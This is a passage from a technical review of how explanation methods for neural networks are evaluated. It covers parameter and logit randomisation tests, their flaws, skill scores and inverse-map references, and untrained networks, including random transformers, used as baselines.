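Part of this change may come from the formula, which divides the rise in entropy by the original entropy. A map that already has high entropy can only get a low score. With 100 bins, the highest possible score is about 0.10 if the original entropy is 4.2, and about 2.07 if it is 1.5. Hedström, Weber and colleagues see the division as an advantage that makes scores more comparable between methods. But it also favours methods whose original maps are simple, and Guided Backpropagation tends to produce clean maps with much of the background missing. While the original test favours noisy methods, this version may give an advantage to methods that produce clean maps.

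### What the repairs leave unsolved

The two explainers from the beginning of this section are a useful check on the repairs.

| Explainer | Original test | Smooth version | Efficient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh random maps | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Desired result | Low | Low | Above 0 |

The random generator still passes the smooth version, because an average of 50 random maps is another random map, and two such averages are as unrelated as two single maps. A simple extra check that would detect this explainer is to run it twice on the same network, photograph and class and see whether the maps agree. But this wouldn't detect gradient noise, because the gradient is the same every time for the same input.

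The efficient version does better here. Neither explainer's histogram changes much when the network changes, so neither gets a clearly positive score. In the experiments, random maps consistently scored lower than on the original test. In some settings, though, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly lower than random maps. Since random maps should score about 0, the maps of those methods must have gained little complexity, or even lost some.

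It is also doubtful that a faithful map has to become more complex. For a linear model, the gradient map is the list of weights, and it explains both the trained and the randomised model perfectly. It still scores 0 if the random weights have the same histogram as the trained ones.

Conversely, an uninformative map can become more complex. An explainer could return the output of an edge detector and add more noise the less confident the network is. Randomisation makes the network less confident, so the entropy of the map rises and the explainer passes. The map reflects the network's confidence but not which pixels the network used.

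Both repairs also add settings. The smooth version needs a noise level and a number of copies, and suitable values may differ between, for example, photographs and climate data. The efficient version needs a number of bins, which Hedström, Weber and colleagues set to 100 by experiment after standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results. The scores may also depend on incidental features of the data, such as the size of objects in photographs.

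Neither repair was designed for the random-logit test, which has the same weakness. Noise makes the maps for two classes less similar, just as it makes the maps for two networks less similar. One could average the maps for each class over noisy copies before comparing them, but a random generator would still pass.

### Which similarity measure?

Researchers still used the parameter randomisation test in 2026, with a variety of similarity measures, and the choice of measure can decide whether a method passes. For example, *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces an attribution map as part of its own computation. After full randomisation, this map appeared to clearly fail the test, because its cosine similarity with the original was 0.963. But it passed by two other measures. The rank correlation between the two maps over image patches was negative, and the overlap between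 their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

The high cosine similarity is not surprising for a smooth map with no negative values. If two unrelated maps have positive values with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

This is 0.96 when the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean. Cosine similarity therefore mostly measures the average brightness that the two maps share. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for such maps. Two other methods in its comparison also had cosine similarities near 1 after randomisation, although their rankings had changed. One of them was RISE, which estimates importance by masking random parts of the image.

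The similarity between two maps is sometimes undefined. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the cascade to several methods on 565 images, including LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide groups of neighbouring pixels and measure the effect on the output. For a fully random ResNet-50, hiding the groups did not change the output, so both methods returned a constant map. The Spearman correlation is undefined for a constant map because its values cannot be ranked, so the paper set the similarity to 0 by convention.

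For that network, a constant map is arguably the right answer, because no group of pixels mattered more than another. But a method that returned a blank map because of a programming error would also get 0, the best score.

Other researchers have reduced the role of the test or looked for alternatives. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the criticisms by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) call the current state of evaluation "pre-paradigmatic". They propose a criterion called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, which concerns how well an explanation aligns with its model and brings existing evaluation methods into one framework. They applied it to text, images and tabular data. This criterion is closer to what users want to know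 than a low similarity score, which shows only that two maps differ.

### A necessary condition at best

Passing a test would not establish faithfulness even if the test had no noise problem, because a map can depend on the network and still be wrong. Suppose a programming error turns every gradient map upside down. The flipped maps depend on the weights and the class as much as the correct ones. Spearman correlation does not change when the pixels of both maps are rearranged in the same way, so the flipped maps get the same score as the correct ones on both tests. In the four-feature example, the gradient maps (3, 1, −2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0, 3) have a correlation of −0.4. Reversed, they become (0, −2, 1, 3) and (3, 0, 2, −1), and the correlation is still −0.4.

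SSIM doesn't detect the error either, since it compares patches at matching positions in two maps that are both upside down. The repairs also fail to detect it, because averaging upside-down maps produces another upside-down map, and turning a map upside down leaves its histogram unchanged. A user shown such a map for a photograph of a bird in a tree might conclude that the network had relied on the grass below. An occlusion test would probably reveal the mistake, because blurring the grass would hardly affect the output.

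Failing one of these tests does show that a map is unfaithful, if a faithful map must change when the class or the weights change. Dembinsky and colleagues list the parameter randomisation test as a measure of fidelity, but their rationale also relies on failure, since they argue that an explanation that does not change is probably generic. Adebayo and colleagues likewise described a lack of change as a way to rule out a method for certain tasks, and hoped that readers would not treat their results as a verdict on existing methods.

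Binder and colleagues propose using the parameter randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation changes the map, not to compare methods by score. This avoids rewarding noise, but it barely distinguishes between methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues found that randomisation changed the maps of every method they tested to some degree, so all of them pass, including Guided Backpropagation. A pass therefore rules out an explainer that ignores the weights entirely, like the edge detector, but not one that returns random numbers.

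## Why failing does not show that an explanation ignores the model

If a map barely changes when a researcher randomises the weights, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation method ignores the weights. That inference needs four premises:

1. A high similarity score means that the two maps contain nearly the same information.
2. The maps are similar because of how the method treats the network, not because both were made from the same input.
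3. Randomising the weights changed which features the output depends on.
4. On the images in the test, a trained and an untrained network should rely on different features.
5. Therefore, the method ignores the weights.

Critics have disputed all four premises. Their objections rescue some of the methods that did badly in 2018, but not all of them.

### Lost signs and shared zeros

A high score can mislead if the researcher discards part of each map before comparing them. Suppose a linear model has the input (10, 1, 0.1, 0.1). The table compares the maps for trained weights of (3, 1, −2, 0) and random weights of (−1, 2, 0, 3).

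| Method | Trained map | Random map | Spearman with signs | Spearman without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1, −2, 0) | (−1, 2, 0, 3) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Gradient times input | (30, 1, −0.2, 0) | (−10, 2, 0, 0.3) | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The first input value is so large that the first feature has the largest product of weight and input, ignoring sign, with either set of weights. This feature is the strongest evidence for the class in the trained model and the strongest evidence against it in the random one, but dropping the signs hides that difference. The correlation is high only when we both multiply the weights by the input and drop the signs. With either step alone, it is negative.

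The first published results are a similar case. In a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that networks with random weights gave explanations much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for Integrated Gradients, two choices in the analysis caused this. They re-examined the method on MNIST with a black baseline.

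One choice was to take absolute values. The other was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image and always get an attribution of zero. Suppose a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the other values are positive and unrelated. For large maps, the expected Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This is 0.86 if half the pixels are zero and 0.98 if 80% are, whatever the two networks have learned.

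When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying the images by unrelated random vectors gave almost the same correlation, 0.424, so 0.4 was about as low as the score could go. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included.

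They also drew positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. As the cascade progressed, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. The sum of the attributions also shrank because the logit had collapsed, but rescaling each picture for display hides this.

Adebayo and colleagues discussed these concerns in their longer paper. One good reply is that many people do look at unsigned maps, and for them the unsigned score measures the right thing. Another is that Sundararajan and Taly wanted more work on how viewers read the pictures, and did not argue that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy.

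The other reply is that keeping the signs can make the test too easy to pass. Signed correlations average 0 whenever a random network is as likely to produce a map as the same map with its signs flipped, so a researcher who keeps the signs should also check how far individual correlations are from 0.

Scaling can also inflate SSIM. Binder and colleagues advise against dividing a map by its largest absolute value, because this maximum varies a lot between maps. Suppose one extreme pixel sets the scale, so that the values elsewhere have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. With the usual SSIM constants for maps between −1 and 1, two unrelated patches of these values have an SSIM of about 0.95, because the constants are much larger than the variances.

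All of this also applies to the random-logit test. If the second set of weights in the table belonged to another class instead of a random model, the scores would be the same.

### The input appears in both maps

Even a correct similarity score may reflect the photograph more than the method's use of the network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the size of this effect in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by comparing the usual version of Integrated Gradients with one that omits the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

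On the Inception network, the maps made without multiplying by the input looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, while the usual maps still showed the structure of the picture. Removing the multiplication also almost halved the maps' SSIM with the original. DeepLIFT without this multiplication also changed with the weights.

They then tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as the cascade began, and the median cosine similarity with the original was close to zero. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible pattern like the outline of a bird. They also summed the attributions over each list to get one score per word, so positive and negative values could cancel.

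Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images, but they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. When they used Spearman correlation, the median was close to zero for both. The difference may therefore have as much to do with how people display and compare the maps as with the type of data. Their averages also cover only ten examples of each kind.

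The input can also affect a map in other ways. LIME and KernelSHAP score groups of pixels, and an algorithm divides the photograph into these groups before the network is involved. In *Playing the network backward*, the LIME and KernelSHAP maps for VGG-16 and a vision transformer kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86 under randomisation because the borders of the groups stayed in place. Their Spearman correlation was low because the scores inside the groups changed.

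Shared structure isn't an error. In the linear example, the first feature contributes 30 to one logit and −10 to the other, so it matters most in both models. A defender of the test can reply that shared structure may still mislead the user about what the network learned. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplication, which lets the user see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

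*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) removes the shared structure by making the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class scores higher there, and a negative score only if no other class scores lower. In the cascade, this made gradient times input much more sensitive to the weights and removed much of the bird that remained visible in ordinary LRP maps. However, when the weights are random, the class that wins each pixel is also largely random. The surviving pixels are then scattered, which would lower the similarity even if the method were no more faithful.

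The random-logit test has the same weakness, since both of its maps come from one photograph.

### What survives above the trained layers

In the early steps of the cascade, most of the network is still trained. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should then keep part of its pattern. They write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers, which become random. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, then $f$ doesn't either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after the randomisation.

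To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it with five different seeds. In the LRP maps from both before and after randomisation, the surface of a lake, skin and grass were irrelevant, while the outline of a fish, the contours of fingers, and a golf ball and its hole stood out. When they explained the output of layer 12 directly, without the layers above, the lake and the grass already had little relevance.

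The features that do get through tend to keep their relative importance. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and each large one is at least $K$ times as big as any small one. The unit's new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is at most

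$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

With equal numbers of large and small activations and $K = 10$, this probability is about 3%. It rises to 25% with a hundred small activations for each large one. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 images and found them rather low. The regions that activate the lower layers most strongly will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever happens in the higher layers.

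This result concerns a single unit, and the evidence that it extends to a whole network consists of example maps. It also applies more to the size of a contribution than to its sign. A strongly active channel that supported the class before randomisation may count against it afterwards, so the preserved structure is clearest in unsigned maps.

Networks with skip connections preserve even more. A skip connection copies a layer's input forward and adds it to the layer's output, so part of the signal bypasses the weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed correlated with their original values. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was correct because the network was still doing much the same thing. The relevance that passed through the random weights changed a lot, but it was the smaller part of the total.

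This last case matters mainly for independent randomisation, in which the output layer keeps its trained weights. A cascade randomises the output layer first, and Hedström and colleagues found in 2024 that this step alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to chance. The network's predictions have then changed completely, even if the same patches of grass still have no effect on them.

The best reply to the wider argument is that it explains why the maps would be somewhat similar, but not why they would be nearly identical. Even if the lower layers respond to most of a bird, the upper layers can still change which parts count for the class and which count against it. A map that shows no trace of such a change leaves out part of how the model uses the image.

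Binder and colleagues suggest refining the test by scoring only the pixels that the trained lower layers respond to, or by subtracting the part of the map that comes through the skip connections. They admit that both refinements are hard to define formally or have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be the same for every network.

The random-logit test changes no weights, but the argument still applies because another class's output weights are another choice of $g$.

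### Changing the order

Randomising from the input upwards destroys the trained features first. Hedström and colleagues compared this order with the usual one on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step with both orders, but the SSIM scores differed greatly. Every explanation method did better when randomisation started at the input, and the gaps between methods shrank. With the usual order, LRP with the z⁺-rule and Guided Backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, but now they reacted clearly. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

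To find out why, the researchers looked at LRP-ε explanations of both an intermediate layer and the output. Randomising the first layer disturbed both explanations. Randomising the last layer disturbed only the explanation of the output, and disturbed it less. They conclude that starting the randomisation at the input disrupts the network's reasoning more effectively, but they call for more studies.

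But a better score when layers are randomised from the input upwards does not show that a method takes the last layers into account. A map made with the z⁺-rule changes as soon as the layers near the input do, so only randomising from the output downwards can reveal that the method ignores the last layers.

Some researchers now compare several orders of randomisation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method that hides parts of an image to explain how close the network places it to another image. The paper tests the method by shuffling the weights within layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. In an example that compared a bee with a fly, the structure of the map disappeared after the first step in both the top-down and bottom-up tests, and correlations were low in all three tests. So leaving the lower layers intact does not make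 every method return a similar map.

Randomising all the parameters at once avoids the question of order. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting weather and climate models, takes this approach and adds two controls. It compares the maps of several random networks with one another, and it compares maps with the input. If two random networks produce similar maps, the similarity cannot come from training. For forecasts of Hurricane Laura, the Integrated Gradients maps shared almost no spatial patterns with the input.

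Still, a fully random network keeps its architecture, and the test no longer shows which layers a method depends on.

### Pictures with only one object

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random one can hardly respond to anything else, so the correct saliency maps for the two networks may be similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity cannot be used to judge the explanation method. They think the same may happen on ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

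They describe the problem with a causal graph. The map $S$ depends on the image $x$ and on the model. The task, meaning the images and labels used for training, influences both the trained model and the images that researchers explain. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding and propose averaging over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability of task $t$ given image $x$. The original test used only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

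"Confounding" is perhaps too strong a word. The researchers decide whether to use the trained or the random network, so the comparison is sound for the task they chose, but it is hard to generalise from that task to others.

Yona and Greenfeld built new tasks in which the label depended on only part of the picture:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whether the digit was intact.
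- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- **Pairs of photographs.** They joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

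They compared the gradient with Guided Backpropagation, which had done badly in the original test. On the new tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. With the added shapes, both methods highlighted whichever object determined the label. With the pairs, both highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for a network without the fine-tuning covered both photographs.

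This shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect training. But the evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and the comparison is with a fully random network, so it doesn't show that the method uses the upper layers. The maps for "digit" and "shape" also came from two separate networks. The lower layers of each network may have learned to respond less to the irrelevant object, and a method that depended only on those layers would then highlight the right object in both cases. A harder test would be to train one network to name both the digit and the shape, and then produce a map for each.

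Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method should depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones. If a method passes whenever its map changes on at least one task, nearly every method will pass.

The choice of pictures matters for the random-logit test too. In a photograph of a single cat, the cat may be evidence both for "Persian cat" and against "teapot", so the unsigned maps for the two classes may rightly look alike. The test is much more convincing with a picture that contains an object from each class.

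### Failures that the objections do not explain

LRP-α1β0 still fails when one allows for all of these objections. For a positive logit, taking absolute values does not change its map, because the method passes down only positive contributions and the map has no negative values. The input image cannot be the main cause of the failure either. Gradient times input also multiplies by the input, yet its maps change with the class, while Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-α1β0 maps were almost identical across classes.

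Ordinary gradients pass back through the same trained layers but don't converge the way the z⁺-rule must under the rank-one theorem, so preserved features don't explain the failure. The choice of task doesn't explain it either, because LRP also failed to separate the zebra from the elephant in Gu and colleagues' example.

A narrower criticism of Guided Backpropagation still holds. Its map depends on the lower layers, but hardly on the last layer or the chosen class.

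Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give a more sympathetic account of both methods. They show that Guided Backpropagation, LRP-α1β0 and two related methods discard terms that would pull the map away from the layer's activations, so the map ends up pointing in much the same direction as the input. On this view, the map shows the information from the input that the network used, and is not meant to score each pixel's effect on the output.

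They also prove that, in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, the map is approximately the input itself. This extends the earlier result for Guided Backpropagation to more methods and to non-Gaussian weights. The calculation uses the weights, so it is not quite right to say that these methods ignore them. But in that network, almost any random weights would give the user the same picture.

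## Random maps and untrained networks as zero points for scores

An estimator's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, because estimators use different scales. Sparseness, a complexity estimator, runs from 0 to 1, and Faithfulness Correlation runs from −1 to 1; for both, 1 is the best score. The Local Lipschitz Estimate, a robustness estimator, has a best score of 0 and no upper limit. Some estimators also give excellent scores to maps that carry no information. Both randomisation tests, for example, do this when the maps are fresh random numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for a zero point, using either a random map or an untrained network.

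### The skill score

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, borrowed a solution from weather forecasting, where a skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a reference forecast. If $q$ is the method's score, $q_r$ the reference's score and $q^*$ a perfect score, the skill is

$$S = \frac{q - q_r}{q^* - q_r}.$$

The reference always gets 0 and a perfect score always gets 1. The formula takes two forms, depending on the perfect score:

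$$S = 1 - \frac{q}{q_r} \quad \text{if } q^* = 0, \qquad\qquad S = \frac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r} \quad \text{if } q^* = 1.$$

If a perfect score is 0 and the reference scores 0.8, a method that scores 0.2 has a skill of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If a perfect score is 1 and the reference scores 0.2, a method that scores 0.6 has a skill of (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A method that does worse than the reference has negative skill.

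The skill depends on how bad the reference is. If the reference in the first example scored 1.6 instead of 0.8, the skill would rise to 0.875 although the method had not changed. A very bad reference also gives good methods similar skills. When a perfect score is 0, skills of 0.85 and 0.93 correspond to raw scores of 15% and 7% of the reference score, so one raw score is about twice the other.

### Explaining which decade a temperature map comes from

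Bommer and colleagues trained networks to recognise which decade a world map of annual mean temperature came from. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model, which covered the years 1920 to 2080 and differed only in their starting conditions. Each map had 144 by 95 grid points, and the 20 classes were the decades between 1900 and 2100. The predicted year was the average of the decades' midpoints, weighted by the probability the network gave each decade.

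One network was fully connected and the other was convolutional. Their test accuracies were similar (about 67% and 71%), so accuracy is unlikely to explain differences between their skill scores. For the fully connected network, the researchers graded nine explanation methods with ten estimators, two from each of the five families. They averaged each skill score over 50 maps, drawn at random from those the network had dated correctly. The reference was an array of random numbers between 0 and 1.

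All the methods had high robustness skill, from 0.85 to 0.93. Skill on the parameter randomisation test ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, but on the random-logit test it was only 0.1 to 0.58. Bommer and colleagues attribute the low random-logit skill to the similarity between neighbouring decades and recommend the test for problems with clearly separated classes.

That explanation is sensible but probably incomplete. The researchers describe the random-logit score as an average over all the other classes, which include distant decades as well as neighbouring ones. The explanation method also matters. LRP-α1β0 had the lowest skill on both tests, which the researchers attribute to its ignoring negative contributions.

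The gradient and its averaged variants had higher skill scores than the methods that multiply by the input on the parameter randomisation test, but lower scores on faithfulness. Bommer and colleagues would choose LRP-z for the fully connected network, mainly because of its faithfulness, and suggest adding a gradient-based method such as SmoothGrad to show other aspects of the decision. They did not grade the convolutional network with the random-logit test, but gradient-based methods had the same advantage there under parameter randomisation.

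Problems with the estimator can also affect a skill score. All the methods had low skill on one complexity estimator, the entropy of the attributions. The researchers blame the variability of climate data, but the estimator's scale also contributes. A uniform random map on this grid has an entropy of about 9.33, and a perfect score of 0 requires all the attribution to fall on a single grid point. A map spread evenly over a tenth of the grid, and blank elsewhere, is very concentrated, but its entropy is 7.22, which gives it a skill of only 0.23.

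### When the random map is already perfect

Random maps can't provide the zero point for the two randomisation tests. Two independent random maps have a similarity of about 0, which is also the perfect score, so the skill formula divides by a number close to 0. On the climate grid, the correlation between two random maps has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so 0.01 and −0.01 are equally plausible values. The table shows the skill of three methods with references of 0.01, −0.01 and 1.

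| Method's similarity score | Skill, reference 0.01 | Skill, reference −0.01 | Skill, reference 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −19 | 21 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | −89 | 91 | 0.1 |

With a reference of −0.01, the method whose map hardly changes gets the highest skill.

Bommer and colleagues describe their way round this in an appendix. For most estimators, they drew a new random map whenever the calculation needed another explanation. For randomisation, they kept the same random map throughout, to imitate a method whose explanation stays constant when the network changes. Identical maps have a correlation of 1, so the skill becomes

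$$S = 1 - q.$$

The appendix lists Pearson correlation as the similarity measure for both tests. The random-logit skills of 0.1 to 0.58 correspond to average correlations of 0.9 down to 0.42, and the skills on the parameter randomisation test correspond to correlations of 0.42 down to 0.01.

Keeping the map fixed gives a sensible zero point, but the map no longer needs to be random, since any unchanging map would give the same reference of 1. The skill score also ranks the methods exactly as the raw similarity does, so a method that outputs fresh random numbers each time still scores well.

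Shared evidence also means that a faithful method may not reach the top of the scale in the random-logit test. If the correct maps for two decades have a correlation of 0.4, a faithful method has a skill of only 0.6.

### Comparing a map with its inverse

A single random map is an unreliable reference, even for estimators that give random maps bad scores, because its score varies by chance. Averaging over many random maps helps, but each one requires another run of the estimator.

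Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose comparing a map with its own inverse. The inverse contains the same values in the opposite order, so the feature with the largest attribution receives the smallest, the feature with the second largest receives the second smallest, and so on. For example, the inverse of (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) is (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). The Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two scores:

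$$\text{QGE} = \Psi(e) - \Psi(e^{\text{inv}}).$$

This requires only two runs of the estimator, the same as a comparison with one random map.

The four-feature linear classifier shows why the inverse is a good reference. For class A, the features contribute 3, 4, 2 and 0 to a logit of 9. Eiras-Franco and colleagues use a version of Pixel-Flipping that keeps the highest-ranked features and sets the rest to zero, so a higher score is better. Keeping zero to four features in the correct order gives logits of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 9. Their sum, 29, divided by the number of features gives a score of 7.25. In the inverse order, the logits are 0, 0, 2, 5 and 9, which gives a score of 4.

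The average over all 24 orders is 5.625, halfway between 7.25 and 4. The average falls halfway for any linear model, because the features kept first in one order are those removed first in the other. The QGE of 3.25 is therefore twice the amount by which the map beats the average, and we did not have to score the other 22 orders.

Real networks are not linear, so the relation is only approximate. Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested it on two small datasets with 10 and 9 features, where they could score every possible ranking (3,628,800 and 362,880). For five inputs from each dataset, they checked how well the QGE preserved the order of the original scores. On the 10-feature dataset, it ordered about 85% of pairs correctly. On either dataset, matching the QGE required averaging over more than six random maps.

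The advantage was smaller in some other settings. For ImageNet networks, the QGE improved the rank correlation with the original scores by 0.11 to 0.15 over a single random map when the maps scored blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 when they scored single pixels. The QGE made almost no difference for Faithfulness Correlation, which can give quite different scores when repeated on the same input.

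A map with a QGE of 0 isn't necessarily average in quality. Replacing a map with its inverse reverses the sign of the QGE, so the QGE averages zero over all rankings. But if features interact, a map and its inverse could both be better than most alternatives, and the QGE would not show this.

The inverse does not solve the problem for the two randomisation tests. Eiras-Franco and colleagues left randomisation estimators out of their comparison because these evaluate a method rather than a single map. One can still calculate a QGE, but it is useless with Spearman correlation. Inverting both maps reverses both rankings and leaves the correlation unchanged, so every method gets a QGE of 0. Inverting only one map changes the sign of the correlation, so the QGE is $\rho - (-\rho) = 2\rho$, twice the original score.

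Their experiments with an untrained network suggest a different kind of reference. On the 10-feature dataset, the Pixel-Flipping scores of all the rankings had a standard deviation of 0.191 for the trained network and 0.001 for the untrained one. The untrained network's output barely changed whichever features were set to zero, so a good ranking could score little better than a bad one.

### Untrained networks as the reference

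An untrained network is a more demanding reference than an array of random numbers because its maps come from the same architecture, input and explanation method as the maps under test. Anything that these produce without training will also appear in the reference.

*PhysSAE* (2026) tests whether networks trained to solve differential equations represent particular physical quantities. One possible reference shuffles a quantity's values across the grid, but this destroys smoothness. Since the networks compute smooth functions, every smooth quantity in the study passed easily. The paper therefore uses five untrained networks with the same architecture and networks trained on other equations. A trained network has to beat the 95th percentile of their scores. A random map of independent pixels is likely to be too easy a reference for the same reason, since real attribution maps are often smooth.

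*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) similarly uses untrained language models to measure how much training improves predictions of people's recorded brain responses. It calls them a "matched reference" rather than a permutation test because comparison with them shows what training adds to the architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) and the fitted readout.

Two recent tools for weather models apply the idea to attribution maps. For the Hurricane Laura forecasts, the developers of *GNN-VIEW* compared the Integrated Gradients maps of the trained network and five random ones in four kinds of pairs:

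| Pair | What its similarity measures |
|---|---|
| Trained and random | How far the map depends on training |
| Random and random | How similar the maps are without any training |
| Trained and input | How far the trained network's map copies the input |
| Random and input | How far a random network's map copies the input |

The study uses Pearson rather than Spearman correlation because the model mostly uses nearby grid points, so most attributions are almost zero. These near-zero values would raise the Spearman correlation, much as black pixels do on MNIST.

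The random networks' maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's maps. This was true for forecasts of temperature and rainfall, and for the ranking of the model's input fields. The developers found the same pattern for 50 targets chosen at random and for the 50 with the largest forecast errors. Gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients.

Comparing the maps of different random networks makes the usual score easier to interpret. Suppose the trained and random maps correlate at 0.3. If the random maps correlate at 0.8 with one another, training has clearly moved the map away from what the architecture and input produce alone. If they also correlate at 0.3, the trained map is no more unusual than any of the random ones. A good result doesn't require a gap between the two correlations, though, because when both are close to 0, every network has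 its own map and there is no common pattern for training to change.

Some of the similarity between the random networks' explanations may be correct, because the model copies the latest value of the forecast variable directly to the output, so even a random network depends on that input. The developers never removed this value in their deletion tests, because any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. Removing the other inputs that Integrated Gradients ranked highly changed the forecast more than removing inputs at random or in order of size. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the randomisation result.

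Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, tested four methods on Microsoft's weather model Aurora in three cases: humidity over the Alps, temperature over the North Atlantic and humidity over the tropical Pacific. They randomised the whole model with five seeds for each case, which gave 15 runs per method. In most runs the map collapsed, becoming almost constant. The energy ratio compares the strength of the spatial pattern after randomisation with its original strength.

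| Method | Collapsed maps | Mean energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 of 15 | 0.0007 |
| Integrated Gradients | 15 of 15 | 0.00006 |
| RISE | 15 of 15 | 0.00006 |
| ViT-CX | 15 of 15 | 0.0002 |

ViT-CX is a method for vision transformers that hides groups of similar image regions. The gradient's average correlation with the original map was 0.009, no higher than the researchers' reference for spatial noise. They did not report correlations for the other three methods, whose maps had all collapsed.

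A tiny energy ratio shows that the map became weaker, but not that its pattern changed. Halving all the weights in a ten-layer linear network makes the gradient 1,024 times smaller but leaves its pattern unchanged. The scale of the random weights can therefore affect the ratio. Koprolin and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence that their code works, and note that they tested most methods with only one group of settings.

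### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Researchers have also used untrained networks to check explanations of what a language model represents internally. At every layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates this list $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

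Each $d_j$ is a direction, and most of the coefficients $z_j$, called latents, are zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a concept the model has learned.

Researchers use other language models to label latents because there are too many to label by hand. A model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. A model then uses that description to predict where else the latent is active. The auto-interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing scores 0.5.

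Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score depends on training. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the trained model,
- the model as it was before training,
- models with Gaussian random weights that matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, either with or without the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input),
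- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings the random models scored similarly to the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was clearer in the smallest model and narrowed in the larger ones. On several other common measures, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations, the random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control.

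The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure. The word "trainers" is rare, and even an untrained model represents it by the same vector whenever it occurs at the input. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

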